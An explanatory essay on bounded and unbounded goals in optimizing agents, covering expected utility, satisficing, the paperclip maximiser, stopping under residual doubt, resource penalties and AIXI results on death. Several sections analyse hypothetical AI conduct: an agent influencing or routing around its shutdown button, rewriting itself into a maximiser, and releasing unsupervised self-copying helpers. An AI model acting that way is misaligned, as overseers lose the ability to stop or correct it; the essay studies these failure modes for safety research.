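# Bounded and unbounded goals in optimizing agents: when they stop, what they consume and how they compete

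## What makes a goal bounded or unbounded?

In decision theory and AI safety, a goal is bounded if there is a limit to how well an agent can achieve it, and unbounded if there is no such limit. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. "Make a million paperclips" is a bounded goal, and "make as many paperclips as possible" is an unbounded one. The difference affects when an agent stops working, how much material and energy it uses, and how it deals with other agents that need the same things. Economists have long studied bounded goals in people, such as when a consumer has had enough of some good. AI safety researchers are interested in the distinction because they worry that a very capable system with an unbounded goal might never have a reason to leave any resource alone.

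The contrast between the two orders involves several properties that don't always occur together. A goal may have a ceiling that the agent never reaches, or one that it reaches at once and then has to maintain forever. Distinguishing these cases takes a few definitions.

### Utility, expectation and discounting

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The numbers describe choices and imply nothing about feelings. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will bring about, the theory scores actions by their expected utility: take each possible outcome of the action, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

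EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o).

A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, whatever its utility function. The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, points out that this takes a lot of information. Someone torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him can only guess at the outcomes, and knows even less about their probabilities. An idealised paperclip maker can get these numbers more easily. Suppose it must choose between a machine that will certainly make 10 clips and one that will make either 30 or none, with even odds. If utility is the number of clips, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 15 against 10. If clips beyond the tenth add nothing, the safe machine is better, with 10 against 5. So a limit in the goal affects which risks an agent takes as well as how much it makes.

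Discounting means valuing later results less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a paperclip that arrives next year counts for about 0.95 of a clip today, and one that arrives in fifty years counts for about 0.09. One clip a year forever, starting now, is then worth a total of 21 clips today. Discounting can therefore cap the value of an endless stream, but if yearly output grows by 5% or more a year, the total has no limit.

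### Five objectives for one paperclip maker

Let *n* be the number of clips the agent has made so far, *N* a target such as a million, *k* a positive constant, and *T* a date. Here are five objectives one might write for the same agent.

| Objective | Utility | Upper limit | Can the agent reach it? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | u = n | None | There is nothing to reach | None |
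| Capped count | u = min(n, N) | N | Yes, with clip number N | None, though the work has a finish |
| Levelling curve | u = n/(n + k) | 1 | No | None |
| Stock band | u = 1 while the stock stays within a band around N, otherwise 0 | 1 at any moment | Yes, for as long as the stock holds | None |
| Dated order | u = 1 if N clips exist by time T, otherwise 0 | 1 | Yes | T |

The goal of making as many metal objects as possible is unbounded, because more is always better and no state completes it. The supply of metal within reach may limit how many the agent can make, but it gives the agent no reason to stop before the metal runs out.

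The capped count and the dated order are completable goals, meaning that there is a reachable state after which nothing more can be gained. An agent with the capped count that is still short after a century has the same reason to continue as it had on the first day, whereas an agent with the dated order has no reason to continue after the date *T*, whether or not it succeeded. If the target is a million clips, making 999,999 earns almost the full score under the capped count and nothing under the dated order. An agent that is running late on the dated order will therefore accept a gamble with poor odds that an agent with the capped count would turn down.

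Whether the agent can finish for good also depends on what *n* counts. If *n* is the number of clips the agent *has made*, it can never fall, and the millionth clip permanently satisfies the capped count. If *n* is the number of clips in existence, rust and theft could lower it, so the agent would have to keep protecting the clips. That would bring the goal close to the stock band, which is a maintenance goal, meaning one of keeping some quantity within a range, with a limit but no end date. A thermostat is a familiar example. Surplus clips are as bad as missing ones in the stock band, so the agent has no use for unlimited production, but its work never ends. The limit of 1 applies only at each moment. If the agent gets one point for each year in the band, the total grows for as long as the years continue, unless a discount rate caps it.

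The levelling curve matters most for the arguments about AI. If *k* is 1,000, a thousand clips give a utility of 0.5, nine thousand give 0.9, ninety-nine thousand give 0.99, and 999,000 give 0.999. Utility never reaches 1, yet every further clip raises it. So a goal can be bounded even if it can never be completed. (A goal that can be completed is always bounded, because the utility of the completed state is an upper limit.) When outcomes are certain, an agent with the levelling curve ranks them exactly as an agent with the plain count does, because both prefer more clips to fewer. If both agents value only clips, and each can turn the next ton of metal into clips without risk, both will do it.

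The ceiling does change the agent's choices when there is risk. Suppose the agent can have 9,000 clips for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of no clips or some larger number. If it values clips by the plain count, it gambles whenever the prize exceeds 18,000. With the levelling curve, it refuses however large the prize is, because the gamble can never be worth more than 0.5 and the certain 9,000 clips are worth 0.9.

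The ceiling also makes a difference once the agent values something besides clips. Suppose each clip carries a penalty of one hundred-thousandth of a unit of utility, for the metal or for the trouble to others. The levelling curve minus the total penalty peaks at exactly 9,000 clips, so the agent stops there. The plain count minus the same penalty has no peak, because each new clip adds a whole unit and subtracts only one hundred-thousandth. The first agent stops because of the ceiling and the penalty together. With the ceiling alone, its utility function would still be bounded, but it would never stop making clips.

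A goal that can be completed may still require enormous resources if its target is large enough. An order for 10³⁰ one-gram paperclips can be completed in theory, but the clips would weigh more than a hundred times as much as the Earth. The Alignment Forum's *Task (goal)*, a reference entry on a site for research into AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), sets a stricter standard. It defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "As many paperclips as possible" fails because it covers every clip anywhere in space and future time. The entry's subtler example of failure is Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse gives a broomstick an order that sounds bounded, to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop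 floods.

### A limit in the goal or in the decision rule

The limits discussed so far are all in the utility function, which the agent maximises. Another approach is to leave the goal alone and change how the agent chooses. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for this. In his Nobel lecture (1978), Simon explains that a decision maker who does not start with a list of alternatives has to search for them. The searcher forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for, and takes the first one that meets it. Simon's reason was that finding the ideal moment to stop would require estimating the marginal costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complicated to work out.

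The "bounded" in "bounded rationality", Simon's name for the wider theory, refers to limits on what the agent knows and can compute. The agent's goal can still be unbounded. Simon also notes that the aspiration level, unlike a fixed target such as *N*, rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce, so an agent that satisfices in his sense may keep raising its aspiration level as it succeeds.

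Schmidtz, who acknowledges that Simon anticipated his account, distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Satisficing is a stopping rule: in a cafeteria line, a satisficer takes the first meal that is good enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out. Moderation concerns how much one wants in the first place. The two vary independently. Someone who aims to be a millionaire by thirty may satisfice with an immoderate idea of what is satisfactory, and an optimiser may find that a quite modest bundle of goods satisfies her most. A paperclip maker that maximises the capped count is an optimiser, and it is moderate if *N* is modest. One whose goal is the plain count, but which adopts the first plan it finds that should produce a billion clips, is an immoderate satisficer.

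A limit in the rule seems to me the weaker of the two, and Schmidtz's discussion suggests why.

Finding a good enough option is a reason to stop searching, but not a reason to reject a better option that is already available. Suppose a seller has simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for a house, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. According to Schmidtz, the seller cannot justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too. The philosopher Michael Slote, whom Schmidtz is answering, thinks a rational person may take the lesser option without a special reason. Schmidtz replies that people do leave some choices to impulse, as when a commuter grabs any blouse from the closet, but that knowingly choosing the worse option is irrational. He thinks satisficing is worthwhile only when it saves time and effort for other ends, whereas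 a person may value moderation for itself. If he is right, an agent that can search with almost no time or effort, and has no other ends, has little reason to satisfice.

Sometimes, though, the goal has no stopping point, so the rule has to supply one. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving, so that waiting one more day is always better. Someone who waits whenever waiting is better never drinks it. The sensible course is to pick a day, say New Year's Eve, and keep to it, because picking some day is better than never drinking the wine, even though no argument shows that day to be better than the next.

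Writers on alignment use "satisficer" a little differently. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, the term means an agent that aims to reach a set level of utility rather than maximise it. In the usual formal version, the agent accepts any action whose expected utility passes the threshold, including actions that far exceed it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that such an agent might turn itself into a maximiser.

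### The paperclip maximiser

An open-ended goal is usually illustrated with a superhuman machine that maximizes a simple count. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". It would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

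LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the paperclip maximizer example to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and a post on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human, rather than a machine ordered to make paperclips. This is why the paperclips were renamed molecular "squiggles". The two versions differ over where the goal comes from, but in both the goal is open-ended, and the scale of the disaster depends on that. A machine that came to want exactly forty squiggles would not cause such a disaster, at least if it stopped at forty.

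The paperclip example generalizes to goals that don't involve manufacturing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, and one of his examples is an agent that computes the digits of pi indefinitely. The digits have no mass, but the agent needs physical computers to store them and compute more.

Goals that can be completed may be safer than goals that can't. The Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* sets out the case for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) that carries out limited tasks, rather than a "Sovereign" that acts on its own long-term plans. A task can be completed within a limited area and time. The system can ask its users questions before and during the work. It also needs only enough power for its task, while a Sovereign would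 presumably improve itself as far as it could. The entry claims this last advantage only in principle, and only if researchers can solve the safety problems that come with it. One such problem is whether an agent will stop if it can never be certain it has finished.

Writing down a completable goal is harder than the million-paperclip example suggests. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the example of a system that can "paint all cars pink" without filling its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions could affect, with pink-painted cars. The instruction becomes a maintenance goal with no end if "all cars" includes future models, even though it sounds like a task that can be finished. If the system scores itself by the number of pink cars, it also has a reason to build more cars.

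## Does an agent with a completable goal stop once the goal is met?

An agent stops when no other action has a higher expected utility than stopping. A completable goal has a state after which there is nothing more to gain, but the agent has to judge from evidence whether it has reached that state, and the evidence may be misleading. A counting machine may have skipped a paperclip, a camera may have failed, or a record may contain an error. A maximiser gives each of these possibilities some probability, and together they can be a reason to keep working after the goal is met.

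### Residual doubt

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, with no deadline. Its machines have counted a million, and it puts the probability of success at 99.9%. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. If it recounts and makes up any shortfall, the probability might rise to 99.99% and the expected utility to 0.9999, so recounting is better as long as it carries no penalty. The agent then faces the same choice with less to gain, and stopping never becomes the better option. It can go on to build better sensors, test them against one another, and guard the clips against thieves and rust.

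In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that an AI told to make a million paperclips would have reason to continue after making them. A reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed", so counting and recounting the clips has a higher expected utility than halting. A fixed target therefore does not by itself prevent what he calls "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns much of the matter within its reach into equipment that serves its goal. He allows exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation system and for a goal that also penalises plans with very wide effects on the world. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, reduces the order to ten paperclips. The argument still works because it depends on the agent's doubt, not on the size of the target.

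The sorcerer's apprentice runs into the same problem when he orders a broom to fill one cauldron and it floods the workshop. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) treats the broom as a computer program that predicts how well each available action would score, searches for as long as it has time, and picks an action with a high expected score. The score has a ceiling, since the broom doesn't earn a point for every bucket. Soares finds two faults in the program. Its score leaves out everything else the apprentice cares about, and it makes the *expected* score as large as possible. A broom that assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full will look for ways to use any spare resources to raise that probability. Another pail of water could help, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

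Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal can still contain an open-ended optimiser. For example, a subprocess might optimise the system's memory use without limit. Checking that the main goal is limited would not reveal such a subprocess.

Bostrom's version needs a further premise, though. A chance of failure gives the agent a reason to continue only if continuing could reduce that chance. If the agent suspects that all its memories and sensors are false, recounting the clips with the same sensors wouldn't settle the matter, so this doubt gives it no reason to recount. A recount is also useful only if it could lead the agent to make missing clips, because the utility function depends on the number of clips and not on the agent's confidence. If the goal is for a million clips to exist by Friday, the agent has a reason to check before then, but a recount on Saturday can't change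 whether it succeeded, however unsure it is.

### What happens when effort has a cost

Free effort is the other premise, and a little calculus shows how much depends on it. Let *r* be the amount of some resource that the agent spends on making, checking and guarding the clips, and suppose that the chance of failure after spending *r* is e^(−kr). The constant *k* sets how fast doubt shrinks. With *k* = 1, each unit reduces the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was. If each unit also costs the agent *c* in utility, its expected utility is

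EU(r) = 1 − e^(−kr) − cr.

Another unit is worth buying as long as it removes more doubt than it costs. The rate at which doubt falls is ke^(−kr), which shrinks as *r* grows, and the agent stops when this rate has fallen to *c*:

ke^(−kr) = c, so r = (1/k) ln(k/c).

With *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.001, the agent stops after using 6.9 units of resources, when the chance of failure is 0.1%. If *c* is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the agent uses only twice as much, stopping after 13.8 units, when the chance of failure is one in a million. With *c* = 0, the equation has no solution and the agent never stops.

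The agent's doubt shrinks exponentially if each unit of resources it uses provides an independent check that catches a fixed share of the remaining errors. Doubt often shrinks more slowly. Suppose the agent relies on a counting machine and initially treats every possible error rate as equally likely. After *r* test counts without a mistake, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(r + 2) that the next count will be wrong, which is close to 1/r for large *r*. If each test lowers utility by *c*, the expected utility is about 1 − 1/r − cr. This is highest at r = 1/√c, so the agent stops there.

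| Cost of a unit (c) | Units spent if doubt is e^(−r) | Units spent if doubt is 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.6 | 1,000,000 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the cost falls by a factor of a billion. Spending rises fourfold if doubt shrinks exponentially, and more than 30,000-fold if doubt shrinks as 1/r. At a cost of 0.000001, the agent whose doubt shrinks as 1/r spends 72 times as much as the other, yet its chance of failure is still one in a thousand, compared with one in a million.

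Exponential checks can also use a lot of resources if *k* is small. With *k* = 0.00001 and *c* = 0.000001, the agent uses about 230,000 units and stops with a 10% chance of failure. So we can't predict the stopping point from *c* alone or from the general shape of the curve.

However an agent's confidence rises with effort, the most that further effort can gain is the doubt that remains. If completing the goal is worth 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure it has done so, it can gain at most 0.001. If it counts each unit of resources it uses as a loss of 0.000001, it will use no more than 1,000 further units. Any fixed penalty above zero per unit therefore makes the agent stop eventually, so a completable goal need not lead to endless expansion. But the limit may be too high to be reassuring. If the unit is a ton of steel and the agent counts each ton as a loss of a trillionth of the goal's value,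 the limit for the last 0.1% of doubt is a billion tons, or about half of what the world produces in a year.

The effect of a penalty on resource use depends on how large it is relative to the value of the goal. If a designer makes completing the order worth a thousand units of utility instead of one and leaves the penalty unchanged, the agent behaves as though the penalty had been divided by a thousand. A designer who raises the value to stress that an order is important may therefore remove most of the restraint.

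How the goal scores a near miss also matters. If the goal is the capped count rather than all-or-nothing, a 0.1% chance of being one clip short lowers the expected score by only a billionth of the full score. With a penalty of 0.000001 for each unit used, the agent would not use even one unit to remove that chance. Graded scoring helps less against the possibility that the entire stock is an illusion, because the whole score is then at risk.

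### Whose cost is it?

The cost in these calculations is part of the agent's utility function, which is different from a cost to its owner. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* objects that a machine which never stopped optimising would be absurd, because no one would pay the electricity bill. The owner would mind the bill, but it matters to an agent that values only paperclips only if the owner might cut off the power before the agent has finished. The agent would then have reason to secure its power supply as well as to economise. Human workers get tired and bored, so they have reasons of their own to limit their effort. As Soares points out, a programmer could make a system that tires, but doesn't have to.

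People also stop checking because they have other things to do. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of working hours and a queue of orders, each worth 1 and each taking a hundred hours. If it is 99.9% sure it has filled the current order, an hour of recounting can gain at most 0.001 and loses about 0.01 in other work, so it moves on to the next order. This works because the hours are scarce. If the agent can easily build a second machine to do the recounting, it can recount and fill the next order at the same time. And if one of its other goals is open-ended, it will stop recounting paperclips but use the same resources for that goal.

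A designer can deliberately add a penalty for resource use to the agent's objective, but the agent will respond to the penalty as written. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when an objective depends on only some variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. If the designer penalises electricity use but forgets land, the agent has a reason to cover any amount of land with equipment to save a little electricity. If the penalty applies only to the agent's own consumption, the agent can avoid it by building a helper that consumes resources instead. One member of the reading group proposes limiting the total energy that an AI may use, counting all activity under its control, but admits to not knowing how to write that condition.

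Even a complete account of resources would not measure harm, since some very harmful actions use few resources. An agent that wants to protect its clips might use the fewest resources by disabling the locks on someone else's warehouse and storing the clips there. A heavy penalty for using energy or steel would not prevent this, and might make it more attractive than building a warehouse.

If the cost is set too high, the agent stops too early or never starts. In the exponential case, an agent with *c* equal to or greater than *k* does nothing, because even its first unit of effort costs at least as much as it gains. At *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the agent stops after 0.7 units of effort, with a 50% chance of failure. The designer therefore needs some idea of how difficult the task is before setting the cost.

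Another member of the reading group thinks the difficulty is exaggerated, because one could order the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. If the agent can't understand the part about disturbing the world, this person argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". Soares's talk contains a reply, in a note about natural-language instructions. A system may understand a sentence perfectly well, but somebody still has to make that meaning part of its objective. The objection does show that a count of paperclips is harder to specify than it looks, but "without disturbing the world" seems harder still, because every action disturbs the world a little and the designer has to say which disturbances matter. Soares lists separate research problems here, including "mild optimization", the attempt to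 define what it means for a system not to try too hard, and "impact measures", which are meant to keep unexpected side effects small.

The owner might instead try to stop the agent with a button. In Soares's example, pressing the button changes the broom's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The broom can be uncertain about this goal too. If the definition of "suspended" has a loophole, the broom may satisfy it while a helper keeps carrying water, in case the broom is wrong about whether anyone pressed the button. Even with a perfect definition, the broom would have a strong incentive to influence whether the button gets pressed. Soares describes an attempt to remove that incentive by making the expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. The broom then acts as if the probability of a press were zero. It won't tamper with the button, but it will also accept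 a software update that deletes the button as useless code. As of 2017, Soares knew of no method that avoided all of these faults. Whether current AI systems interfere with their own shutdown has to be tested by experiment.

### Reaching a state and keeping it

Many software agents do stop, because they choose what to do from their current goals and drop a goal once it is met. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes "belief-desire-intention" agents, which have beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans for achieving them. The most common type of goal in these systems is an achievement goal, which the agent keeps until it has brought about some state. For example, a Mars rover that has to perform a science experiment performs it and then removes it from its list.

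These systems usually treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, and count it as complete when a plan for it has succeeded. The termination condition, the test for when the agent should stop, is a separate step in the program. The rover doesn't compare the expected utility of stopping with that of repeating the experiment. Once it has dropped the goal, it gains no utility from pursuing it further, so a remaining doubt of 0.1% doesn't affect what it does. However, the rover also stops when it falsely believes the goal is complete. Harland and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs are generally true but not guaranteed to be, and that plans generally succeed but sometimes fail. For a rover with a limited battery, occasionally marking an experiment as done by mistake is probably better than repeating it endlessly.

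They contribute a finer measure of how close a goal is to completion, calculated from the resources a plan uses and the effects it produces. An agent with this measure can decide, for instance, whether a short deadline extension would be enough to finish a task. They build on earlier work by van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, in which a goal has a progress score and a minimum value at which the agent considers it fully satisfied. The minimum gives the agent a definite stopping point, but someone has to choose it.

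An agent never completes a maintenance goal. The rover must always have enough charge to return to its base, and it can never drop this goal because the charge could run low at any time. It has to monitor the battery and act when the charge falls too far. Harland and colleagues also want the agent to suspend or abandon an experiment if it can predict that finishing would leave it with too little charge to get back.

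The stopping-point formula shows how this difference affects resource use. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each year in which its stock of clips stays within the required band, and each year's precautions affect only that year. With *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.001, it uses 6.9 units every year, or 690 in a century and 6,900 in a millennium. An agent that only has to reach the target uses 6.9 units once. In any one year the maintenance agent is as restrained as the other agent, but it never finishes its work, however much it uses. Guarding clips that must continue to exist is a goal of this kind.

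An ordinary instruction can be ambiguous about whether its goal can be completed. "Fill the cauldron" might mean that the cauldron must be full once or that it must stay full. Under the second reading, the broom should occasionally bring more water to replace what evaporates, but it still shouldn't flood the room.

### Episodes, rewards and the agent's own end

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and learns to maximize its total future reward. Researchers distinguish episodic tasks from continuing ones. An episodic task ends, as a game of chess does, and the agent then starts over. A continuing task, such as keeping a building at a steady temperature, has no last step, so designers usually discount later rewards to keep the total finite.

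In an episodic task, the program that runs the task normally decides when an episode is over. In chess, for example, that program ends the game at checkmate, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether it has won and can't prolong the game to make sure. An agent that works outside such a program, in a factory or on the internet, may have nothing to end the episode for it.

No rewards arrive after an episode ends, so the value from then on is zero. Whether the agent prefers that to continuing depends on the rewards it would otherwise receive. A robot that gets −1 for each step until it leaves a maze will hurry to the exit, but it will stay if it gets +1 for each step instead. If each step's reward counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, staying forever is worth 10, and the robot will leave only if the reward for exiting is more than 10.

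Negative rewards can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step it takes to reach an exit 50 steps away, but a pit two steps away also ends the episode. Without discounting, the robot's total reward is −50 if it goes to the exit and −2 if it goes to the pit. It will choose the pit unless it gets a bonus of more than 48 for reaching the exit.

The same effect appears in a very general model of an agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run it. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent will die, meaning it will receive no more observations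 and take no more actions. With a total of 0.97, the agent acts as though it had a 3% chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent which maximises total reward treats death in this sense exactly like a permanent state with zero reward.

Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such a fatal action whenever one is available.

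A small change in the rewards can reverse the agent's behaviour. If its possible rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, subtracting 1 from both gives −0.8 and −0.2. The difference between them is unchanged, and in an endless task the agent would make the same choices. But death still has a value of zero, which was below both rewards and is now above both. This result depends on the designer having left death out of the rewards. If the designer gives death an explicit reward and subtracts 1 from that too, the agent behaves as it did before.

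Two ways of rewarding an agent for the same order of a million paperclips can give it opposite incentives about being switched off. An agent rewarded for every day the clips exist has a reason to survive indefinitely. One penalized for every day until the order is complete has a reason to finish, but also a reason to end its own existence before finishing if that is quicker. If the agent instead receives a single reward on completion, it has a reason to survive until it gets the reward. Once it is certain that it has received the reward, it has no reason either to survive or to end its existence, because it has nothing left to gain or lose.

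AIXI itself, which has to learn what its environment is like, can also become wrongly confident that it is safe. Martin and colleagues show that each time it survives a dangerous step, it shifts its belief towards a world without the danger. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it can't learn from that. Its estimate of the risk of death falls towards zero along the path it takes, even if the true risk stays the same. It may still believe that a path it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

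Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself enough to threaten people, and nobody would have to define in advance what counts as too capable. They call the proposal tentative, noting that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself. Such an agent would be of limited use for making paperclips, since it would stop as soon as it found a way to die, even if it hadn't made the number requested.

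## Does an agent that settles for "enough" stay that way?

An agent can avoid endless recounting if it stops as soon as its expected result passes a threshold. For example, it might stop once it is 90% sure that it has filled an order. But if it can rewrite its own program or build other agents, some of the plans that pass the threshold may involve removing this stopping rule or building an agent without one.

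### Becoming a maximiser

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has built ten clips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it stops making clips and doesn't keep recounting the ones it has.

The argument begins by comparing a maximiser and a satisficer with the same utility function U. The satisficer sometimes passes over the best decision, so it can't do better on average. Writing E for expectation,

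E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

Suppose the satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self, which should do at least as well. This may be the simpler plan for an agent that can easily edit its own program. The maximiser has no threshold, so it won't stop at nine clips. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers can rule out every variant of this move. He allows an exception for situations in which other agents punish maximisers.

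The inequality shows that a satisficer will find becoming a maximiser acceptable whenever it finds staying a satisficer acceptable. It doesn't show that the satisficer has any reason to prefer becoming one, so it falls short of the claim in the title. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky more carefully describes a satisficer as "reflectively consistent", because it approves of building another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable", because it may also approve of building a maximiser. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it would only build other paperclip maximisers.

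For a satisficer to have a positive reason to change, staying as it is must fall short of the target. A reader called BruceyB supplied such a case in the comments on Armstrong's post. A game-show contestant with a target of 9 expected clips faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 clips, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore

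½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will turn down the 9 and take the 10, which gives

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the rewrite meets her target. The example works only if that target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9, since a lower one gives her no reason to change and a higher one is out of reach. She also doesn't need to become a maximiser permanently, because a rule to refuse the first prize would bring the same 9 expected clips and have no effect after the show. In a more complicated world, though, the right special rule may be hard to find, and a general maximising program may be easier to write.

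The contestant's difficulty comes from choosing one move at a time. An agent that follows updateless decision theory picks a whole strategy in advance and keeps to it, so it would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this as further support for his view, because such an agent would already behave like a maximiser. In this game it would, because only the best strategy reaches the target. But as another reader pointed out, when several strategies reach the target, the updateless satisficer can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule, whereas a maximiser has to take the best.

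### Averaging first or capping first

Armstrong's argument applies to only one of two agents that people call satisficers. If *n* is the number of clips, his agent in effect has the score min(E[n], 9). It averages over possible outcomes, then ignores any amount by which the average exceeds 9. The other agent maximises the capped count, E[min(n, 9)], so it applies the cap to each outcome before averaging.

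A reader of the post illustrates the difference between Armstrong's threshold and the capped count with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ clips and otherwise produces none. The expected number of clips is 10, which passes Armstrong's threshold, although the agent will almost certainly end up with none. Under the capped count, the gamble's expected value is only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent will make nine clips instead.

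The agent with the capped count gains nothing on the game show by becoming an open-ended maximiser, because it values the 9 and the 10 equally and so scores 8.5 either way. In other situations the change could leave it much worse off, because an open-ended maximiser would choose the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble over nine certain clips.

So the argument works against a threshold on expected clips but not against a capped count. Armstrong replied to a similar objection that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. I think he is right, which makes the objection less reassuring, because a maximiser with a capped count is the agent that keeps recounting its clips.

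A designer could combine the two limits. LessWrong's reference page *Mild optimization* describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and which accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This agent can ignore tiny gains in the probability of success, and it rejects plans that are unlikely to work. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme, and a plan to replace itself with a maximiser may pass too.

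| Rule | A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips, otherwise none | Recounting after nine clips | Becoming an open-ended maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any plan with E[n] ≥ 9 | Acceptable | Not needed | Acceptable if the expected total is at least 9 |
| Maximise E[min(n, 9)] | Rejected for nine certain clips | Continues while it adds certainty at no cost | Gains nothing |
| Accept any plan with E[min(n, 9)] ≥ 8.5 | Unacceptable | Not needed | Acceptable if the maximiser is very likely to make nine |

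### Helpers that keep going

An agent that gains nothing from having more than nine clips may still make more if the extras don't lower its score. Suppose it can bend nine clips by hand with a 99% chance of success, or release a self-copying factory that has a 99.9% chance of making the nine and will then keep making more. If failure means no clips at all, the expected scores, capped at nine, are 8.91 and 8.991. An agent that maximises this score releases the factory, and one that accepts any expected score above 8.5 may do either. An off switch on the factory wouldn't raise either agent's score, so either might leave it out to save a little effort.

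One of Armstrong's readers thought this was a more realistic problem than self-modification. Building a resource-gathering helper is often a simple way to reach a target, and the helper may keep gathering resources unsupervised after the target is met. Another reader added that the helper doesn't have to be a maximiser, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough.

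Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case about laziness in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes a very lazy person who seems safe to be around until they see a chance to create a much harder-working servant. A lazy AI could likewise build a tireless one. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if there were an easy enough way.

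The comparison assumes a lazy person who dislikes working but doesn't mind how much work a servant does. Someone who wanted only a modest amount of work done in the world, by anyone, would have no use for a tireless servant. The obvious reply is therefore to make the agent count what its helpers do. In a version of this on LessWrong, building a second system that optimises hard would count as optimising too hard, even if building it took the first system little effort. Building a second *mild* system could still be allowed.

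It is hard to decide what such a rule should forbid. A thermostat brings a room to a set temperature, so installing one adds a little optimisation to the world. Forbidding thermostats would leave the agent hardly able to do anything useful, but allowing them would give it many ways to add optimisation without building anything that looks like another agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could teach an AI the rule. They predict that penalising an AI for doing too much on practice problems would produce a "surface patch" that fails as the system becomes more capable and modifies itself. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They base this forecast on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, not on a test of a trained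 system.

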